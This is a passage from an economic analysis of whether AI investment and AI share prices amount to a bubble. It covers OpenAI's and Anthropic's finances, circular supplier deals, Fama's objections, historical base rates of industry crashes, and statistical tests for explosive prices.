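Defenders can point to the improvement in that ratio, while critics can point out that costs rose by $4.1 billion and revenue by only $3.3 billion. The adjusted loss also excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Such pay uses no cash, and the operating loss is only a rough guide to how much cash OpenAI uses. Even so, the contrast with Anthropic's positive operating cash flow is large.

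OpenAI's revenue forecasts have been less reliable than its growth. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue in October 2026 was about $50 billion by its own account, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are not strictly comparable. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company that keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and $20 of cost. OpenAI records only its own share of sales through some partners, which in this example would be $80. Both methods give the same profit, but Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* warns that Anthropic's method inflates its revenue relative to companies that report the smaller figure.

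For the data centres, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic matters more than which company is ahead, because a customer who switches from one to the other still needs computing. Their combined revenue rose 48%, from about $18.3 billion in the second quarter to $27.0 billion in the third. OpenAI achieved its part of this growth with what The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) calls aggressive price cuts. That weakens the claim that customers will buy all the computing on offer, because some of them are buying at prices that don't cover OpenAI's total costs and might buy much less if OpenAI had to break even.

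### When suppliers finance their customers

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. Critics call such deals circular because the supplier's money comes back to it as sales.

Suppose Nvidia buys $10 billion of OpenAI's shares and OpenAI spends the money on chips that cost Nvidia $3 billion to make. Nvidia reports $10 billion of revenue and $7 billion of gross profit, but its cash has fallen by $3 billion because it has, in effect, swapped chips for shares in OpenAI. This could be an excellent trade if OpenAI prospers, but the sale is not evidence that anyone outside the deal wants what the chips produce.

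Anthropic has similar arrangements. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, TSMC, Google and Microsoft, which all sell chips or computing, bought $26.0 billion of its shares. Anthropic also has a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing to it, according to capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

Measuring the demand that remains without such deals requires two corrections. One is for double counting. Suppose a law firm pays $100 for an AI application. The application's developer pays $60 of that to Anthropic, which then pays Amazon $35, and Amazon pays Nvidia $20. The four companies report $215 of revenue between them, but only the law firm's $100 should count as demand, because only that money came from outside the industry.

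The other correction is for money that suppliers invest in their customers. Subtracting a supplier's investment in a customer from its sales to that customer gives a low estimate of the sales that would have happened without the investment, because the customer might have raised the money elsewhere.

Anthropic's customers have so far more than covered its computing expenses, with revenue of $33.2 billion against expenses of $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI's customers covered only about 48% of its adjusted costs in the third quarter. Investors have to supply the rest, and to the extent that they are also OpenAI's suppliers, their sales to it are circular.

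Amazon doesn't disclose how much of AWS's revenue comes from Anthropic, but we can calculate the least that AWS's revenue from other customers could have grown. AWS's quarterly revenue grew by about $12.9 billion over the year, to $46.0 billion. If all $9.9 billion of Anthropic's computing expense had gone to AWS, and none a year earlier, revenue from other customers would still have grown by about 9%. The true figure must be higher, since Anthropic also rents from Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. But 9% would be modest for a company building at this pace, and we can't conclude from this minimum that most of the growth came from other customers.

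### How few customers pay for it

Two customers each accounted for 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer accounted for more than 10%, and the five largest made up about 25%. In the third quarter their share was 21%. Over the past year, the number of customers spending at least $100,000 annually rose from about 950 to 11,900.

This makes Anthropic less vulnerable to losing any one customer, though large buyers can still leave quickly. Sacra gives the example of Spellbook, which makes contract-review software and moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7% of its revenue came from customers breaking its usage policy or commercial terms, and it would lose that revenue if it enforced them.

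Customer concentration is a bigger problem for the owners of data centres. Anthropic has thousands of large customers, but a cloud company that builds data centres for Anthropic is relying on a single customer.

### Whether the customers gain

Demand will last only if customers get more from AI than they pay for it. The best evidence that they do is that they keep buying more. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that a group of existing customers spent about nine times as much as the same group had a year earlier. Few businesses would increase their spending that much on something they had found useless, but they might do so during an expensive experiment and cut back when it ends.

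Surveys support a more cautious view of demand. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Among computing and publishing firms the share is above 60%. Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. Use could therefore grow a lot, but the figures also suggest that revenue depends on a minority of heavy users, many of them probably programmers, and that most firms have not yet seen a reason to adopt AI.

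McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* is the least favourable evidence for those who defend the spending. In its survey, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, no higher than in the previous survey. That share would not reflect even a large increase in gains at companies that already benefit. Companies may also find it hard to tell how much of their profit came from AI. But if AI were raising profits for a growing number of its buyers, the share should eventually rise.

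### Figures that would show that demand is not durable

A defender of the spending should be able to say what would change their mind. The thresholds below are judgements, but anyone can check whether they are met as new accounts and surveys appear.

| Measure | Latest figure | Result that would count against durable demand |
|---|---|---|
| Combined quarterly revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI | $27.0 billion | A fall in two consecutive quarters |
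| Anthropic's net revenue retention | About 900% | Below 100%, meaning existing customers spend less than a year earlier |
| Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing expense | $1.72 | Below $1 over a full year |
| Companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit | 37% | No increase by the end of 2027 |

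## The case that a bubble cannot be identified before it bursts

Some economists take no position on whether AI shares are priced correctly, and doubt that anyone can show prices are wrong while they are still high. The best known is Eugene Fama of the University of Chicago, who shared the 2013 Nobel memorial prize in economics for research on asset prices. These doubts apply mainly to the claim about share prices. Even if nobody can tell today whether Nvidia's shares cost too much, an accountant should be able to work out some years from now whether a particular data centre earned back its cost.

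### A fall that someone could have predicted

In his Nobel lecture, *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing*, Fama (2013) defined a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". A boom followed by a crash meets this definition only if someone could have predicted the crash. In a 2010 interview that Econlib quotes, Fama called most bubbles "twenty-twenty hindsight". He complained that people are always saying prices are too high, and that the public celebrates those who turn out to be right and ignores the others.

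The timing of a warning also matters. Shiller drew attention to high American share prices in December 1996, but they doubled before they fell, so an investor who sold at once would have missed the gain.

A share can be overvalued without being a bubble in Fama's sense. Buyers of the $60 bubble in the earlier example earn 10% a year on average, even though it may burst, which is the same as they would earn on a fairly priced share. Looking for unusually low average returns would therefore not reveal the bubble. In *Fama on bubbles*, Engsted (2014) objects that Fama rejects bubbles because he sees no reliable evidence of predictable falls, when bubbles of this kind need not make returns predictable.

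### The joint-hypothesis problem

To call a price wrong, one needs an estimate of the right price, which requires a model of how much return investors should demand for a given risk. As Fama said in Walker's interview *Eugene Fama*, "You need a model that tells you how prices get formed." Any test of mispricing is therefore also a test of the model. If the market price differs from the model's estimate, either may be wrong. Fama calls this the joint-hypothesis problem.

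Suppose the asset mentioned earlier, which pays $10 a year for ever, sells for $200. An economist whose model gives a fair return of 8% will value it at $125, while one whose model gives 5% will consider the $200 price fair. Ten more payments of $10 would not show which economist was right, because both expected them. If the price then dropped to $125, the first would call it a correction, and the second could reply that investors had become more worried about risk.

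Wang and Chen apply the problem to AI. If an AI share looks expensive, investors may be overpaying, or the analyst may have misjudged the risk or left out the value of businesses the company could start later. Wang and Chen suggest watching whether the gap between price and estimated value persists and grows while other warning signs appear. That would be better evidence than a single estimate, though a mistake in the analyst's valuation model could persist just as long.

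The problem also prevents anyone from proving that prices are right. Fama's argument is no reason to believe that AI shares are fairly priced.

### Why uncertainty about growth makes a share worth more

How high can a price go before no sensible model could justify it? Pastor and Veronesi (2004), in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, a paper that appeared in its final form in 2006, argued that the limit is higher than most people think. They begin with a standard formula for a share whose dividend grows at a constant rate for ever:

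$$\frac{P}{D} = \frac{1}{r-g}$$

Here $P$ is the price, $D$ is next year's dividend, $r$ is the discount rate and $g$ is the growth rate. If the discount rate is 10% and the dividend is certain to grow by 5% a year, the share is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.05), or 20 times next year's dividend.

Now suppose that growth will be either 2% or 8%, with equal chances. The average is still 5%. But the share is worth 12.5 times the dividend if growth is slow and 50 times if it is fast, and the average of those is about 31. Fast growth adds 30 to the multiple of 20, while slow growth takes away only 7.5. In general, uncertainty about growth raises the value:

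$$E\left[\frac{1}{r-g}\right] > \frac{1}{r-E[g]}$$

An investor who pays 31 times the dividend has paid a fair price. If growth then turns out to be 2%, the share loses 60% of its value. That would look like a burst bubble, although nobody made a mistake. Furman uses the same reasoning when he says that a small chance of dominating the world economy could justify Anthropic's valuation.

In Pastor and Veronesi's example, a share costs 50 times its dividend and the discount rate is 20%. If investors knew the dividend's growth rate, it would have to be 18% a year to justify the price. If they instead consider every rate within about seven percentage points of their average forecast equally likely, an average of 13.06% is enough. But this works only because of extreme cases. About 62% of the share's value comes from the 7% of cases in which the dividend grows by more than 19% a year for ever,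 which no company could manage.

Pastor and Veronesi's full model makes less extreme assumptions. In it, competition eventually ends a company's unusually high profits. The model values companies relative to book value, which is roughly what they own minus what they owe, as recorded in their accounts. Pastor and Veronesi used it to value the Nasdaq, the American exchange where many technology shares trade, as of 10 March 2000, when its main index peaked. The results below assume that Nasdaq companies will earn 3 percentage points a year more on their book value than companies on the older exchanges, for an average of 20 years. They also assume that investors want an extra 3% a year for holding shares in general instead of safe bonds.

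| Uncertainty about Nasdaq's extra profitability (standard deviation) | Price relative to book value | Volatility of returns, per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.87 | 24.5% |
| 3 points | 7.41 | 40.4% |
| 3.38 points | 8.55 | 46.7% |
| Actual figures for 2000 | 8.55 | 41.5% to 47.0% |

The match in price is no evidence for the model, because Pastor and Veronesi chose 3.38 points to produce it. The match in volatility is better evidence. If investors are very unsure about a company's long-run growth, each piece of news should move its share price a lot. Nasdaq share prices did move a lot, but speculation can also cause that.

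The model doesn't explain every company's share price. Assuming extra profitability of 4 percentage points a year was enough to justify the prices of Cisco and Yahoo. Under the same assumption, justifying the prices of Amazon and the travel site Priceline required so much uncertainty that their shares' volatility should have been 147% and 192%, which Pastor and Veronesi considered implausible. Amazon's price was among the hardest to justify, yet it later became one of the world's largest companies, so failing this test is a poor guide to which companies will succeed.

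They concluded that the prices in 2000 could be explained without irrationality, though they did not claim that investors were fully rational. That possibility is enough to show that a high price alone doesn't establish a bubble.

### How good news could bring share prices down

Uncertainty can explain high prices, but technology booms also tend to end in a sector-wide fall. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) proposed a reason this might happen even if investors are rational and the technology succeeds.

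When few businesses use a new technology, its failure would hurt mainly the companies that make it. A diversified investor would lose little, and so demands little extra return for the risk. As the technology proves productive, the whole economy becomes more likely to adopt it. A disappointment would then damage most of the investor's holdings at once. Investors therefore demand a higher return on shares in the companies that make the technology, which lowers the price they will pay for them.

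For example, suppose the $200 asset is a share in such a company. Good news about the technology raises the share's expected payment from $10 a year to $12, but also makes widespread adoption so likely that investors now want a return of 8% instead of 5%. The good news therefore lowers the share's price by a quarter, to $150.

Investors in this model do not expect prices to fall. The pattern of rising and then falling prices appears only in hindsight, because historians pick out the technologies that did transform the economy, while investors at the time could not know which ones would. Pástor and Veronesi found some support for the model in the internet boom. Between 1997 and 2002 the volatility of Nasdaq shares tripled and their sensitivity to movements in the whole market doubled, as one would expect if their risk was becoming economy-wide. American railway shares also became more sensitive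 to the market in the 1850s.

Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model with the original code and found that the fall in prices appears in a simplified version, in which businesses decide on a single fixed date whether to adopt the technology. Shortly before that date, a little good news can turn adoption from unlikely to nearly certain, so risk jumps and prices drop. If businesses can adopt at any time, risk rises gradually and the good news about earnings outweighs it. Share prices then climb throughout, except under assumptions that Gutierrez and Ready consider implausible. Pástor and Veronesi had reported that the two versions behave alike, but for the realistic one they showed only the ratio of price to book value, which falls because book value grows faster than the price.

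The internet boom also fits this explanation less well than it first seemed to. If good news had brought prices down, profitability should still have been rising when internet shares collapsed, but Gutierrez and Ready found that it was falling steeply. They also found that AI companies' share prices and profitability rose together from October 2022 to December 2025.

Autumn 2026 looks more like the original model, since AI shares fell sharply after a quarter in which Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue grew quickly. But both companies were still making operating losses, and a simpler explanation is that investors had begun to share lenders' doubts about what AI developers will earn.

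### What happened after 40 industries doubled in price

Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2019) give the best reply to Fama's challenge in *Bubbles for Fama*. They identified 40 booms in American industries using a fixed rule that ignored how each boom ended. Of these, 21 ended in a crash.

"Bubbles for Fama" divided American shares into 48 industries, using a classification that Fama had helped to devise. An industry entered the sample in the first month when its shares had returned at least 100% over two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. Its shares also had to have returned at least 50% over five years, which excluded most recoveries from an earlier slump. A crash was a fall of at least 40% from any later point within the next two years. Under this deadline, a forecaster who called a bubble in 1996 could not count a crash in 2000 as a success.

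Greenwood and colleagues then varied the size of the rise. In this table, a "boom" means that the industry beat the return on safe government debt by at least 40% over the next two years.

| Minimum two-year rise, both in total and relative to the market | Cases | Followed by a crash | Followed by a boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 20% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 14% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 18% |
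| 125% | 21 | 76% | 10% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 13% |

An industry picked at random had a 14% chance of crashing within two years. A very large rise makes a crash much more likely but does not make a further boom more likely.

Yet Fama was right that average returns after a doubling are not unusually low compared with the market. The industries that crashed lost 42% on average over two years, and the others gained 46%. Since there were almost equal numbers of each, the overall average was about zero, and so was the market's return over the same periods. The industries that crashed also rose another 30% on average before they fell. Computer hardware entered the sample in March 1999 and gained a further 113% before it peaked 17 months later. Someone who had bet $100 against it in March 1999 would have been down $113 at the peak, even though it later crashed.

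Comparing these industries with the market makes Fama's case look stronger than it is, however. Industries whose share prices had doubled earned 10% less than safe government debt over the next two years, whereas a typical industry earned 21% more. With only 40 cases, the 10% shortfall could be chance. The evidence is somewhat firmer for rises of at least 150%, after which the average industry earned 17% less than safe debt over one year. The joint-hypothesis problem is a weaker objection here, because few plausible models predict that investors would knowingly accept a lower return on a risky share than on a safe bond.

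Greenwood and colleagues also looked for features that could have distinguished the two groups in advance. These had the clearest differences:

| Feature when the industry entered the sample | Industries that crashed | Industries that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Change over the past year in its volatility rank among all shares, from 0 to 100 | Up 9 | Down 3 |
| Firms that had gone public or issued at least 5% more shares in the past year | 34% | 22% |
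| Acceleration: price rise in the second year, as a share of the price two years earlier | 123% | 91% |
| Average lead of younger firms' returns over older firms' | 5 points | −2 points |
| Price of the whole market relative to ten years of average earnings | 25 | 19 |

Heavy trading was equally common in both groups. Sales growth did not distinguish the groups either, because sales had grown quickly in nearly all of these industries. AI's defenders rely heavily on fast-growing revenue, which may help to show that the technology is useful. But in the American record, such growth did little to predict whether share prices would hold.

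Several of these features also predicted low returns, so Greenwood and colleagues concluded that bubbles can be identified in advance, though imperfectly, even by Fama's definition. They advised taking the evidence "with a grain of salt". The 40 cases are not independent, and the 21 crashes come from only about eight periods, with four industries from 1928 and 1929. They also tested 11 features, so they could expect some to look useful by chance. Six remained after a correction for this. They repeated the exercise on 107 booms in 31 other countries, where 53 crashed and broadly the same features mattered. This is a valuable check, although many countries shared the same booms.

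A high chance of a crash still doesn't prove that a share is overvalued. The fairly priced share in the earlier example had a 50% chance of falling by 60%.

### AI and chip shares in 2026

In January 2026, Greenwood applied some of these clues to AI shares for a radio report, Guo's *Are we in an AI bubble?* (2026). The shares were expensive relative to earnings, though less so than in the late 1990s. Volatility had risen in parts of the market. The share prices of companies such as Microsoft and Meta were rising, but with little acceleration. Greenwood judged this an "early bubble", and Guo added that the clues are not conclusive.

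Greenwood gave neither numbers nor a probability of a crash, so the verdict is informal. It also doesn't establish whether AI shares had risen enough to enter the original sample. This matters because 53% of industries that had beaten the market by 100 percentage points crashed, compared with 20% of those that had beaten it by only 50.

The rise is hard to measure because AI is not one of the 48 industries. Like the internet boom, it is spread over several industries, with Nvidia making chips and Microsoft selling software. A researcher could put together a basket of AI shares, but most people would choose companies already famous for their gains, so the basket would almost certainly show a large rise. Chip shares avoid this problem because they have their own industry, though it includes firms with little connection to AI.

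Greenwood also made his assessment before the autumn fall, and the clues are hard to update once prices have fallen. Falling prices usually increase volatility, which would make a crash seem more likely, but reduce acceleration, which would make one seem less likely. Greenwood and colleagues measured both in the month when an industry's share prices first doubled, so their results provide little evidence about readings taken after the peak. Some sharp falls, such as a drop of 25%, would also be too small to count as a crash under their rule.

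Share issues are easier to follow, but the measure counts the firms that issue shares and ignores the amounts they raise. In an industry of 50 firms, even a record offering like Anthropic's in November 2026 would add only two percentage points.

Other experts reached different verdicts using different measures. In March 2026, two months after Greenwood's "early bubble" verdict, John Higgins of the research firm Capital Economics concluded that the bubble in AI shares had already burst and that a second, rarer kind was still growing (Rogelberg, 2026, *One AI bubble has already burst*). The investment firm GMO (2026) looks for prices that have risen unusually far above their long-run trend. It studied more than 300 such cases and found that in the share markets of large developed countries, prices had always fallen back to the trend. The American market has not fallen back to its trend since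 its peak in December 2021. GMO's rule may yet prove right, but it has no deadline, and it treats the old trend as the correct value, which would be a mistake if AI has permanently raised what companies can earn.

Base rates can therefore give a rough probability of a crash without settling whether a boom is a bubble. Suppose a share costs 31 times its dividend and the discount rate is 10%. One analyst thinks long-run growth of 2% and 8% equally likely, which makes the price fair. Another thinks 2% and 6% equally likely, which makes the share worth only about 19 times its dividend. Both see a 50% chance that the price will fall by 60%. If growth is 2%, the crash will not show which analyst was right, since both gave it the same probability. Growth of 8% would show that the second was wrong, and anyone could check this because both had stated their forecasts.

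## What statistical tests of share prices find

Some economists look for bubbles without estimating what a share is worth. A bubble can last only while buyers expect it to keep growing, so its growth should be visible in the share price. *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1* (Phillips, Shi and Yu, 2013) set out what is now the standard test for such growth. In 2025 and 2026, three research teams applied this test or a close variant to AI shares and reached conflicting conclusions.

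### How the standard test works

The test looks for an explosive price, meaning one whose growth feeds on its own level. Suppose a share pays $20 a year for ever and investors want a return of 10%, which makes it worth $200. If it sells for $260, the extra $60 has to grow by 10% a year, so the price rises by a larger amount each time. A price without a bubble should behave more like a random walk, in which nobody can predict the next change. Here a coin toss decides whether the random walk rises or falls by $6:

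| Year | Random walk: price | Next change | Bubble: price | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $260 | +$6 | $260.00 | +$6.00 |
| 2 | $266 | −$6 | $266.00 | +$6.60 |
| 3 | $260 | −$6 | $272.60 | +$7.26 |
| 4 | $254 | +$6 | $279.86 | +$7.99 |

In the random walk, the current price is no help in predicting the next change. In the bubble, each extra dollar of price adds ten cents to the next change. A regression, which fits a line to data, measures this link:

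$$\Delta y_t = \alpha + \beta\,y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\Delta y_t$ is the change in price, $y_{t-1}$ is the previous price, $\alpha$ is a constant and $\varepsilon_t$ is random variation. The test is about $\beta$, which is 0 for the random walk and 0.1 for the bubble. Phillips and colleagues also include earlier price changes in the regression to allow for short-lived momentum.

Researchers often use the logarithm of the price, or the price relative to dividends. On a logarithmic scale, a share that gains 50% every year rises in a straight line, and $\beta$ is zero. So fast growth alone doesn't count as explosive. The growth rate has to increase, as it does in the bubble above, from 2.3% in the first year to 2.9% in the fourth.

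Real prices are noisy, so the estimate of $\beta$ will rarely be exactly zero even if there is no bubble. The researcher therefore calculates the t-ratio by dividing the estimate by its standard error, which measures how far chance could plausibly have moved it. Chance alone would rarely produce a high t-ratio.

A single regression over fifty years could easily miss a two-year bubble, especially if prices then crashed. The researcher therefore repeats the regression over every stretch of the data of at least a minimum length and keeps the largest t-ratio. With 31 years of monthly prices and a minimum length of 38 months, this takes about 56,000 regressions.

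With so many windows tested, some will produce a high t-ratio by chance. To allow for this, the researcher puts thousands of simulated random walks through the same procedure and finds the critical value, which only 5% of them exceed. Searching more windows raises this value. Phillips and colleagues obtained 1.56 when the shortest window covered 40% of the data, and 2.14 when it covered 10%.

To date a bubble, the researcher fixes the end of the window at each month in turn, varies only the start and again keeps the largest t-ratio. The bubble begins in the first month when this number exceeds its critical value and ends when it drops back below. Researchers can also ignore episodes shorter than, say, a year, though Phillips and colleagues admit that any such minimum is arbitrary. The calculation for a given month uses no later prices, which partly addresses Fama's complaint that people recognise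 bubbles only in hindsight.

Phillips and colleagues tried the test on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from 1871 to 2010. It detected the famous episodes, including those around the crashes of 1929 and 1987 and the dot-com bubble. An older version of the test, in which every window starts at the first observation, found only two episodes in the same 140 years.

But the new test also picked out the banking panic of 1907 and the crash of 1974, when share prices were falling. A fall that speeds up can also produce a positive $\beta$, so a positive result does not always mean that prices are too high. Phillips and colleagues also accept that a changing discount rate can make a price temporarily explosive without any bubble. They often use the term "exuberance", which they say may be rational or irrational.

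### Allowing for changes in volatility

The usual critical values are calculated on the assumption that the typical size of a share's price swings stays about the same. AI share prices can move little for months and then swing widely after an earnings report, so a test using these values may wrongly indicate explosive growth.

Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble? Robust Date-Stamping for Periods of Exuberance*, corrected for this by taking their critical values from simulated random walks whose volatility changes over time. They also required the signal to last at least two months before counting a bubble as having begun. Like the older version of the standard test, theirs can find only one bubble per share.

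They applied it to daily prices of twelve large companies from 2018 to early 2026:

| Company | Explosive episode |
|---|---|
| Tesla | June 2020 to March 2021 |
| Nvidia | November 2023 to September 2024 |
| TSMC, which manufactures advanced chips | From September 2025, still under way when the data ended |
| Alphabet | From October 2025, still under way |
| Micron, which makes memory chips | From October 2025, still under way |
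| Meta, Broadcom, Palantir, ASML | Short episodes |
| Apple, Microsoft, Amazon | No sustained episode |

Exuberance was therefore widespread but came at different times. Sarkar and Wells identify Alphabet and TSMC as the strongest recent cases. The exact dates are less certain than the table suggests, since one of their charts instead shows Nvidia's episode between January and August 2024. They found no exuberance between 2020 and 2026 in the Nasdaq Composite, an index of shares listed on the Nasdaq exchange. The same method dates the index's dot-com bubble from April 1995 to September 2000.

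In a separate test of the whole period since 2022, six of the twelve companies showed signs of a bubble: Alphabet, Nvidia, TSMC, Broadcom, Palantir and Micron. The older test, which assumes constant volatility, flagged eleven. It also flagged ten of the eleven companies with enough data for 2018 to 2020, before the AI boom. Sarkar and Wells reasonably consider that result implausible.

Sarkar and Wells's threshold allows a false alarm about 10% of the time, so one of the twelve companies would probably have looked explosive by luck. Six looked explosive, which is well above that, but chip shares tend to move together and so don't provide independent evidence. The result is weaker on a stricter measure, the 95% confidence interval that Sarkar and Wells calculated for each company's growth coefficient. For most companies, the interval included the value for an ordinary random walk. Only Micron's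 lay entirely in the explosive range, which makes Micron a stronger case than Alphabet or TSMC on this measure.

The companies without a sustained episode may still have had bubbles. When Sarkar and Wells simulated bubbles in shares with strongly changing volatility, their test detected the start of 66% of them, compared with 62% for the older test. Their rules may also end some episodes too early, because the threshold for ending a bubble is five times as high as the one for starting it.

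The explosive episode in Nvidia's shares began when the company reported surprisingly high earnings in November 2023, and it ended after investors stopped raising their expectations so quickly. Sarkar and Wells take this match with the news as a sign that their dates are right, but one would also expect it if investors were responding sensibly to higher profits. The shares did not suffer a lasting collapse when the episode ended. Their price rose from about $18 in January 2023 to $147 in November 2024, two months after the supposed bubble ended. By March 2026 the company was worth about $4.5 trillion.

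### How a new technology can look like a bubble

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*. They argue that the standard test, which central banks use to monitor markets, can wrongly indicate speculation when an important technology arrives.

For example, suppose the $260 share contains no bubble, but investors expect a new technology to bring a single extra payment of $96.63 in five years, on top of the usual $20 a year. At a discount rate of 10%, that payment is worth $60 today, $66 next year and $72.60 the year after, because it is getting closer. The share price will match the bubble column of the table to the cent. Once the company has made the payment, the price will drop back to $200. The drop will look like a crash, even though every buyer paid a fair price.

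Chen and colleagues build this idea into a standard model of share prices. In their model, a technology makes dividends grow faster as businesses adopt it, and the effect fades as it matures. The technology adds this amount to the logarithm of the price relative to dividends:

$$\mathcal{T}_t = \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} \rho^{\,j}\,\delta_{t+1+j}$$

Here $\delta_{t+1+j}$ is the extra dividend growth in a future year, and $\rho$ is a discount factor slightly below one, about 0.97 for American shares. Investors pay for the extra growth before it arrives, so the price at first rises faster than dividends, and the gap closes as dividends catch up.

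Chen and colleagues then simulated share prices with a technology of this kind and no bubble. A test with a 5% threshold should falsely detect a bubble in about 5% of the samples. It did so in 93% when they tested prices relative to their long-run trend, and in 100% when they tested prices relative to dividends. Subtracting the technology's true contribution brought the false-alarm rate down to 5% or less.

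Pástor and Veronesi argued earlier that rational investors can produce a boom and a fall. These simulations suggest that the standard test may be unable to recognise such a case, but how often it fails depends on the set-up. In another simulation by Chen and colleagues, uncertainty about the technology raised the false-alarm rate from 10.4% to 29.0%, still far below 93%. A stronger technology effect produces more false alarms, and nobody knows how strongly AI will affect dividends.

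### Removing technology from the Nasdaq

Researchers studying real share prices have to estimate the technology's contribution before they can subtract it. Chen and colleagues based their estimate on productivity, business investment in information technology and the number of patents granted. For the dot-com boom, they worked out how the Nasdaq had moved with these measures between 1975 and 1990. They used that relationship to predict the index from 1991 onwards, subtracted the prediction from the actual index and ran the standard test on the difference.

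Before this adjustment, the test had flagged a bubble in May 1996 and from November 1999 to March 2000. Afterwards it flagged one only from December 1999 to March 2000, the last few months before the peak. Technology could account for much of the earlier rise.

Even that result is fragile. The test statistic was 1.952, just above the critical value of 1.918 at the 10% level but below the 2.175 needed at the usual 5% level. It fell below the 10% critical value when Chen and colleagues ended the initial period in 1988 or 1992 instead of 1990, or when they used technology data from three or six months earlier. Because the method barely detects the dot-com bubble, it could easily miss a smaller one.

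For the AI boom, Chen and colleagues estimated the relationship from 2006 to 2019 and used it to predict the Nasdaq for 2020 to 2025. The actual index was on average about 17% below the prediction. The test statistic was −0.275, far below the 1.810 needed to pass the 10% threshold, and 121 different choices of the initial period all gave a negative result. A version that added economic and financial data passed the 10% threshold, which they attribute to noise from the extra variables.

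### Why a negative result proves less

Chen and colleagues warn against reading the AI result as proof that there is no bubble. When share prices soar, companies can raise money cheaply and spend more on computers and research. The bubble then raises the technology measures, which in turn raise the estimate of fundamental value.

Suppose a share is worth $200 and sells for $260, a bubble of $60. If the boom in its price leads to technology spending that raises the estimated value to $245, the test can detect only $15 of that bubble. If it still finds explosive growth in the $15, that is evidence of a bubble, and the true bubble must be larger than the one measured. If it finds none, there may be no bubble, or adjusting for the estimated value may have removed most of it.

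This is a particular worry for AI because so much of the boom is spending on computers. A 10% rise in information technology investment raised the predicted Nasdaq by about 4% in the dot-com calculation and by about 23% in the AI calculation. If companies build too many data centres, that spending will make their share prices look more justified, so the test could miss evidence that the shares are overpriced.

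The difference between 4% and 23% also shows how much the relationship has changed over time. Chen and colleagues formally tested whether the coefficients were stable and found that they were not in either period. That makes it risky to use the years before 2020 to judge what the Nasdaq should have been worth afterwards. In the method's favour, they found that share returns did not predict later changes in the technology measures during either boom. This is some evidence that the bubble was not affecting those measures, though the test could have missed a slow effect.

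The standard test found no explosive episode in the Nasdaq index between 2020 and 2025, even without Chen and colleagues' adjustment.

The adjustment made more difference for individual companies. Of the seven largest American technology companies, the standard test flagged Microsoft, Alphabet, Tesla and Nvidia as showing a bubble. When Chen and colleagues allowed for each company's revenue and research spending per share, the signals for Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia disappeared, but Tesla's remained, even at a 1% threshold. Apple, which the standard test had not flagged, now showed a bubble at the 5% threshold. This may reflect a poor model, since revenue and research spending explained only 41% of the variation in Apple's share price, compared with at least 74% for the five companies that showed no bubble after the adjustment.

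### Why the studies disagree

In *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom*, Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025) used the standard test and found far more bubbles than either of the 2026 studies. They detected at least one bubble in the Nasdaq and in the share price of each of the seven large technology companies between January 2017 and January 2025.

| Study | Main correction | Data end | Nasdaq during the AI boom | Companies flagged |
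|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basele and colleagues | Market and industry movements, for companies | January 2025 | Bubble | Six of seven after December 2022 |
| Sarkar and Wells | Changing volatility | Early 2026 | No bubble | Six of twelve since 2022 |
| Chen and colleagues | Technology | December 2025 | No bubble | Tesla and Apple, of seven |

Some of the disagreement arises because some tests use indices and others use individual shares. An index averages many companies, so it can rise at an ordinary pace while the share prices of a few members become explosive. This is how Sarkar and Wells could find a bubble in Alphabet but none in the Nasdaq.

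Raw and adjusted prices also give different results for Alphabet. Sarkar and Wells tested the price alone and found a bubble from October 2025. Chen and colleagues tested the part of the price left after allowing for revenue and research, and found none. Both findings could be correct, because a share price can accelerate along with the business behind it. Whether this is a bubble then depends on whether the revenue growth will last, which tests of past prices can't establish.

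Basele and colleagues found a bubble in the Nasdaq and Chen and colleagues did not, although both used the same standard test. This difference is harder to explain, but the length of the data is probably part of the reason. Chen and colleagues began in 1975 and used a minimum window of 50 months. The Nasdaq's AI rally lasted only 38 months, from its low in October 2022 to the end of their data in December 2025. Any window that covered the whole rally therefore also included much of the 2022 fall, which would tend to make an explosive rise harder to detect. Under Chen and colleagues' rule for setting the minimum, monthly data starting in January 2017 would allow windows of about 18 months.

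A longer sample also raises the critical value. The Nasdaq's largest t-ratio, from the dot-com years, was 2.199. With data up to 2005, this exceeded the 5% critical value of 2.175. When Chen and colleagues extended the data to 2025, the critical value rose to 2.239, and the same t-ratio was no longer significant evidence of a bubble.

In *Magnificent 7*, Grobys used a different method to test daily share prices from May 2016 to January 2025. It looks for growth that is faster than exponential, with a pattern of oscillations that physicists associate with an approaching break. Four of the seven companies showed strong evidence of a bubble, which doesn't settle the matter.

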